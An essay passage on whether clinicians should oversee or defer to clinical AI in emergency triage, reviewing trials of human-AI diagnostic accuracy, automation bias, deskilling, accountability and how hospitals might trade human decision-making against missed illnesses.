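The usual compromise is to let software advise and a clinician decide, which is roughly what the World Medical Association recommends. In theory, the software provides accurate predictions, while the clinician catches its mistakes, adds information the software lacks and can be held accountable for the decision. Experiments have tested some of these expected benefits, with mixed results.

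### Do people and software do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely scores typically vary. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

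The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The accuracy argument is about software that predicts better than clinicians, so on this evidence a hospital that keeps a clinician in charge of such software should expect to lose some accuracy.

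One group of experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

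In over 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a triage nurse would. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. But results varied widely between experiments, many participants were online workers or students, and all the experiments predate mid-2023.

Later trials with doctors and language models have mostly found the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and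 colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases.

| Trial | Model | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
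| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The Goh and Everett figures are scores for diagnostic reasoning, while the Bentegeac figures are the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the top three. Everett's paper gives two different scores for the AI alone.

The structured arrangement nearly closed the gap, so the way clinicians and AI work together clearly matters. The AI was supposed to reach its own answer before considering the clinician's, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on the clinician's. GPT-5 is no longer the strongest model available. A stronger one would presumably raise the figures in the last column, but it would help clinicians only as far as they accepted its advice.

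All three trials used tidy written cases, and none was about triage. The closest test of real triage comes from Copenhagen's emergency phone line. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored calls and estimated every second how likely it was that someone's heart had stopped. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, so dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 in the alert group despite the warnings.

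The dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Across all the calls it processed, the software caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, but only 17.8% of its warnings were right, compared with 55.8% of theirs. Acting on every alert would have caught 54 more arrests in the trial and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. Many people would accept that many extra ambulances for a condition that kills within minutes, but under the protocol each dispatcher decided whether to act on an alert.

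The trial could have missed a small benefit because the researchers designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. An improvement that large was impossible because dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without alerts.

AI assistance sometimes improves clinicians' decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, with the same specificity. In emergency triage, *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* reports a mis-triage rate of 0.9% when staff used a model and 1.2% with traditional triage, although this was a cohort study and the two groups of patients may have differed. Triage has elements of both well-defined detection and open-ended diagnosis,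 and Sánchez finds that AI has helped clinicians more with the former.

### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad

A clinician in charge of software can ignore correct advice, which some researchers call automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team gave AI assistance to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but it didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Similarly, Bentegeac and colleagues found that clinicians corrected themselves in only 85 of the 178 cases where their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right.

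A clinician can also accept wrong advice without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had just completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

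The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below its starting level. But a hospital is unlikely to buy software that is wrong half the time, and people may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that in the trial of PreA, the history-taking chatbot, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received PreA's reports from those of doctors who hadn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, though it can't rule out subtler influence.

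Neglect and bias pull in opposite directions. If a hospital tells its nurses to trust the software more, they will accept more of its good advice and more of its bad advice. What matters is whether they can tell the two apart. Suppose the software is right in a share $q$ of its disagreements with a nurse. The nurse improves on the software only if

$$\frac{\text{share of wrong advice rejected}}{\text{share of correct advice rejected}} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

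Suppose the software is right in two thirds of its disagreements with the nurse. Her overrides then prevent more errors than they cause only if she is more than twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If the software is right in nine tenths of them, she must be more than nine times as likely. Better software therefore makes it harder for the nurse to improve on its decisions, even if her skills don't change.

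The kidney specialists did worse with GPT-5's suggestions than GPT-5 did alone. They rejected 93 correct suggestions, while only 69 of their own first answers had been right. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69 of those cases and the specialists had kept every right answer, they would have corrected fewer errors than they introduced. Although they resisted good advice, they were also good at resisting bad advice, and only one of the 69 right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

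### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

Clinicians can check software only if they can still do the job without it. The best-known evidence of lost skill is a 2025 study from Poland on colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before, according to Sánchez.

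The AI may not have caused the whole drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial designed to look for this effect didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

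| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors had also gained over a year of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. Each doctor aimed to do about 100 examinations with AI, and nobody knows how five years of using software affects triage nurses' skills.

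Emergency services need to keep at least some of the skill, because software breaks down. The Copenhagen software processed only about three quarters of the calls during the trial because of downtime.

### Responsibility without control

A clinician who seldom improves on the software might still be worth keeping as the person who answers for its decisions, but only if the clinician knows what the job is. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Ten had used triage software, and they could change its recommendations but had no clear rule about when they should. One nurse wondered, "Should I take the lead or should AI take the lead?" Another asked who would be responsible if a nurse followed the system's prompts and the patient was treated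 too late.

Mao and colleagues think this uncertainty may lead inexperienced nurses to follow the software because they doubt themselves, while experienced nurses may see that it is wrong but hesitate to change the result in case a dispute follows. The sample was small and head nurses helped recruit it, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger for people in this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although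 automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

If a triage nurse approves 200 software recommendations in a shift and one of them is wrong, the record will show that the nurse approved it. The patient's family can then blame the nurse, who could not realistically have prevented the error. This is poor accountability, and it's unfair to the nurse.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that, according to research, people can't do reliably. He argues that such policies can do further damage by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because people trust the human overseer to catch the errors.

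The same could happen in a hospital. Suppose one triage model would miss 30 critically ill patients a year and a more expensive one would miss 15. The hospital buys the cheaper model because a nurse will check its output. If the nurse catches a third of the misses, 20 patients are still missed, five more than with the better model and no check. The check is still worth keeping because the nurse catches some of the misses, but the hospital should not have counted on it to make up for the worse model.

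### What makes oversight more than nominal?

Whether a nurse can oversee triage software depends partly on time. Checking 200 recommendations for ten seconds each takes about half an hour, but ten seconds is only long enough to notice a typing error, not to examine the patient. Two minutes each would take nearly seven hours. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that researchers are particularly concerned about over-reliance when staff are rushed or overloaded, which is the case at most triage desks. A department could have its nurses focus on the patients for whom errors matter most, such as those the software has placed just below the threshold for urgent care.

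The nurse also needs enough information to judge when the software is wrong. The software's inputs alone give her little basis for disagreeing with it, but seeing and talking to the patient might. Long explanations may not help. Lim and colleagues point out that emergency staff often have no time to consider why a system made its recommendation, and may want only information they can act on. A note that the score relies on a blood pressure reading from two hours ago would be more useful than a list of 40 weighted factors.

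Hospitals could ask nurses to record their own triage level before seeing the software's. That would keep their skills in use and make disagreements visible. But it may also lead to worse decisions. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

Nurses need more than an override button to have real authority to overrule the software. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* notes that nurses remain accountable for the final triage decision even when they must judge whether to overrule a complex model. A nurse who expects trouble for every override that turns out badly, and none for following the software, will follow the software. A hospital could let any nurse move a patient up without giving a reason but require a second opinion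 before moving one down, since, as noted earlier, downgrading a patient needs much stronger evidence than upgrading one.

Feedback may be the hardest condition to meet. If one in 100 patients whom the software rates as low-risk is critically ill, a nurse who accepts every such rating will be right about 99 of them and may never hear about the other. The hospital can tell nurses what happened to their patients, including those whose priority they changed. It can also measure what share of the software's mistakes nurses catch by inserting test cases with known errors, as airports do by projecting images of weapons onto luggage scans. If nurses catch almost none, the hospital shouldn't describe them as a safeguard.

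### What might a human decision cost?

Ashour and El-Banna's projection implies that, at a hospital with 100,000 emergency visits a year, triage software would lead to roughly 120 to 380 fewer missed critical illnesses and 450 to 1,200 more false alarms. A hospital that kept conventional triage without software might forgo that gain.

Ashour and El-Banna modelled these figures by applying the sensitivity and specificity from studies of triage models to an imaginary group of patients. Where a study didn't report how common critical illness was, they generally assumed 5% to 10% of visits. At 5%, the hospital would have 5,000 critically ill patients a year, and a rise in sensitivity of only 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points would mean missing 120 to 380 fewer of them. A modest drop in performance at a new hospital could wipe out that gain.

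The accuracy of nurses working without software is a poor guide to how many catches the hospital would lose by giving them the final say, because they would have the software's advice. If they accepted about half of its useful corrections, as the kidney specialists did, the hospital would lose 60 to 190 of the projected catches each year. The loss would be smaller, and could disappear, if the nurses also spotted patients whom the software missed.

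The earlier calculation about distrustful patients who stay at home can be applied to this gain. Suppose the software avoids $G$ missed cases but still misses a share $s$ of critically ill patients, and staying away is $h$ times as bad as being missed. Each person who stays away is then worse off by $h-s$ on average, so the gain disappears when their number reaches

$$x = \frac{G}{h-s}.$$

The table assumes that the software still misses 20% of critically ill patients.

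| | Low projection | High projection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases avoided per year | 120 | 380 |
| Patients staying away who cancel the gain, if that is as bad as being missed | 150 | 475 |
| The same, if staying away is three times as bad | 43 | 136 |

Out of 5,000 critically ill patients, 43 is less than 1% and 475 is nearly 10%. So even a small share of patients staying away could matter if the gain is small and staying away is very dangerous. Counting false alarms lowers these numbers further. At the earlier ratio of 19 to 1, the net gain is equivalent to preventing 57 to 356 missed cases.

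These totals include only people who would have come if a nurse were deciding. Someone who goes to another hospital instead may lose little. The survey by Rossi and colleagues suggests that avoidance could also be much rarer than distrust.

### Tie-breakers, weights and limits

If some avoidable misses remain after all this and the hospital still sees value in having a nurse decide, it could treat that value in three ways. It could use it only as a tie-breaker when the nurse and the software are equally accurate. It could weigh it against accuracy, stating how much lost accuracy it would justify. Or it could treat it as a limit that rules out automated decisions, however many patients they would save.

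The table shows what a hospital with 100,000 visits a year would choose under each approach. The weight is based on the assumption that the hospital would accept up to 200 more missed cases a year to keep human decisions.

| Missed cases the software would avoid | Tie-breaker | Weight | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| 120 | Software | Nurse | Nurse |
| 380 | Software | Software | Nurse |

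Taken literally, using values only as tie-breakers gives them almost no role, because two ways of deciding are hardly ever exactly equal. One fewer miss in 100,000 visits would be enough to decide the choice. The approach is more reasonable when the hospital can't tell which is more accurate. Given how uncertain the projections are, many hospitals may be in that position for some time.

If keeping nurses in charge of triage leads to 120 additional missed cases, one more patient is missed for every 833 who get a human decision. If it leads to 380, one more is missed for every 263. Few people have a firm view on whether 833 human decisions are worth one missed critical illness, and some will find the question offensive. But a hospital that keeps human triage at that rate has accepted the trade, whether or not anyone calculated it.

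Using weights can also lead to double counting. If patients stay away because they distrust software, the hospital should count that harm under results. A separate bonus for trust or accountability is justified only if it matters apart from its effects.

Treating a value as a limit makes most sense when respecting it does little harm to other patients. A hospital can promise never to deceive patients about who made a decision, and always to give them someone who will answer for it, without moving anyone down the queue. But requiring a nurse to make every triage decision can harm patients whose conditions software would have caught, and they also have a strong claim on the hospital. If a better model would have recognised Iris's heart attack, a defender of this limit would have to tell her husband that she died so that other patients could have a human decision.

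Some philosophers, known as threshold deontologists, hold that moral limits may be crossed when enough is at stake. A hospital might keep clinicians in charge if an algorithm would avoid only ten misses, but let the algorithm decide if it would avoid 380. This avoids the harshest consequences of an absolute limit. But the hospital has to choose the threshold, which is much the same problem as choosing how much weight to give human decisions.

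### What would the public trade?

Choice experiments try to find such numbers by asking people to choose between packages of features. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose between AI systems that varied in six features. Whether a physician had final responsibility carried 46.8% of the total weight in people's choices, an explanation of the decision 27.3%, and testing for discrimination 14.8%. The other three features, including accuracy, together carried 11.1%.

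The weight of a feature in this kind of study depends on how much it varies between the options. If every house on a street costs within £1,000 of the others, buyers will seem not to care about price. The result therefore doesn't show that Danes care four times as much about a physician's responsibility as about accuracy. A physician can also be responsible for a system without making each decision, as the head of a German hospital department is, so the result supports making a physician answerable more clearly than it supports keeping a nurse at the triage desk.

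More recent work suggests that the public would give up some human control for better accuracy. In the study by Rolison and colleagues, people slightly preferred a human, but not once the program was better at avoiding errors. They seem to give modest weight to having a human decide rather than insist on it, at least for a physiotherapy waiting list. Neither study expressed the difference in accuracy as missed illnesses, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many more missed illnesses the public would accept to keep a human in charge.

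An experiment on triage could do that. Researchers would ask people to choose repeatedly between emergency departments that differed in who decided and how many critical illnesses they missed, then estimate a score for each department, such as

$$V = 0.6H - 0.05m.$$

Here $H$ is 1 if a nurse decides and 0 if software does, and $m$ is the number of missed cases per 10,000 visits. With these invented figures, people would accept up to $0.6/0.05 = 12$ more missed cases per 10,000 visits to have a human decide. That is the bottom of the projected range, so they would be indifferent at the low projection and choose software at anything above it.

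The public could be deeply divided even if the average were 12, with half accepting no extra misses and half accepting 24. The wording would probably matter too, since "12 more missed emergencies" sounds worse than a fall in accuracy of 0.12 percentage points, even though both could describe the same department.

### Who should set the rate?

An individual patient can't set the exchange rate for a shared queue, for the same reason that Elsa, Farid and Grace couldn't each choose the rule for the ventilator. Nurses and doctors know most about how triage goes wrong, but they have a stake in keeping the decision, and software companies have the opposite interest. If nobody sets the rate deliberately, a company may set it by default when it chooses the threshold and how easily a nurse can override the software.

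The public has a better claim, because anyone might one day be the patient whom triage misses or the patient who wants an answer. Lim and colleagues suggest a method called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, which uses choice experiments to measure how much weight people give to different moral considerations, then looks for the conclusions most consistent with both the results and ethical theories. A survey might show that people would accept more missed cases among frequent visitors than among others, but a hospital should reject that preference however many people share it.

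Lim and colleagues don't report results from this method, and theorists may disagree about which preferences to reject. Somebody also has to make the final choice. Green's remedy for weak oversight rules is a workable procedure for this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. For triage, a health service could publish how many additional missed cases it would accept to keep humans making the decisions, its reasons, and the share of planted errors its nurses catch. Patients' groups could then challenge the number, as they challenged the five-year cap in the UK liver score.
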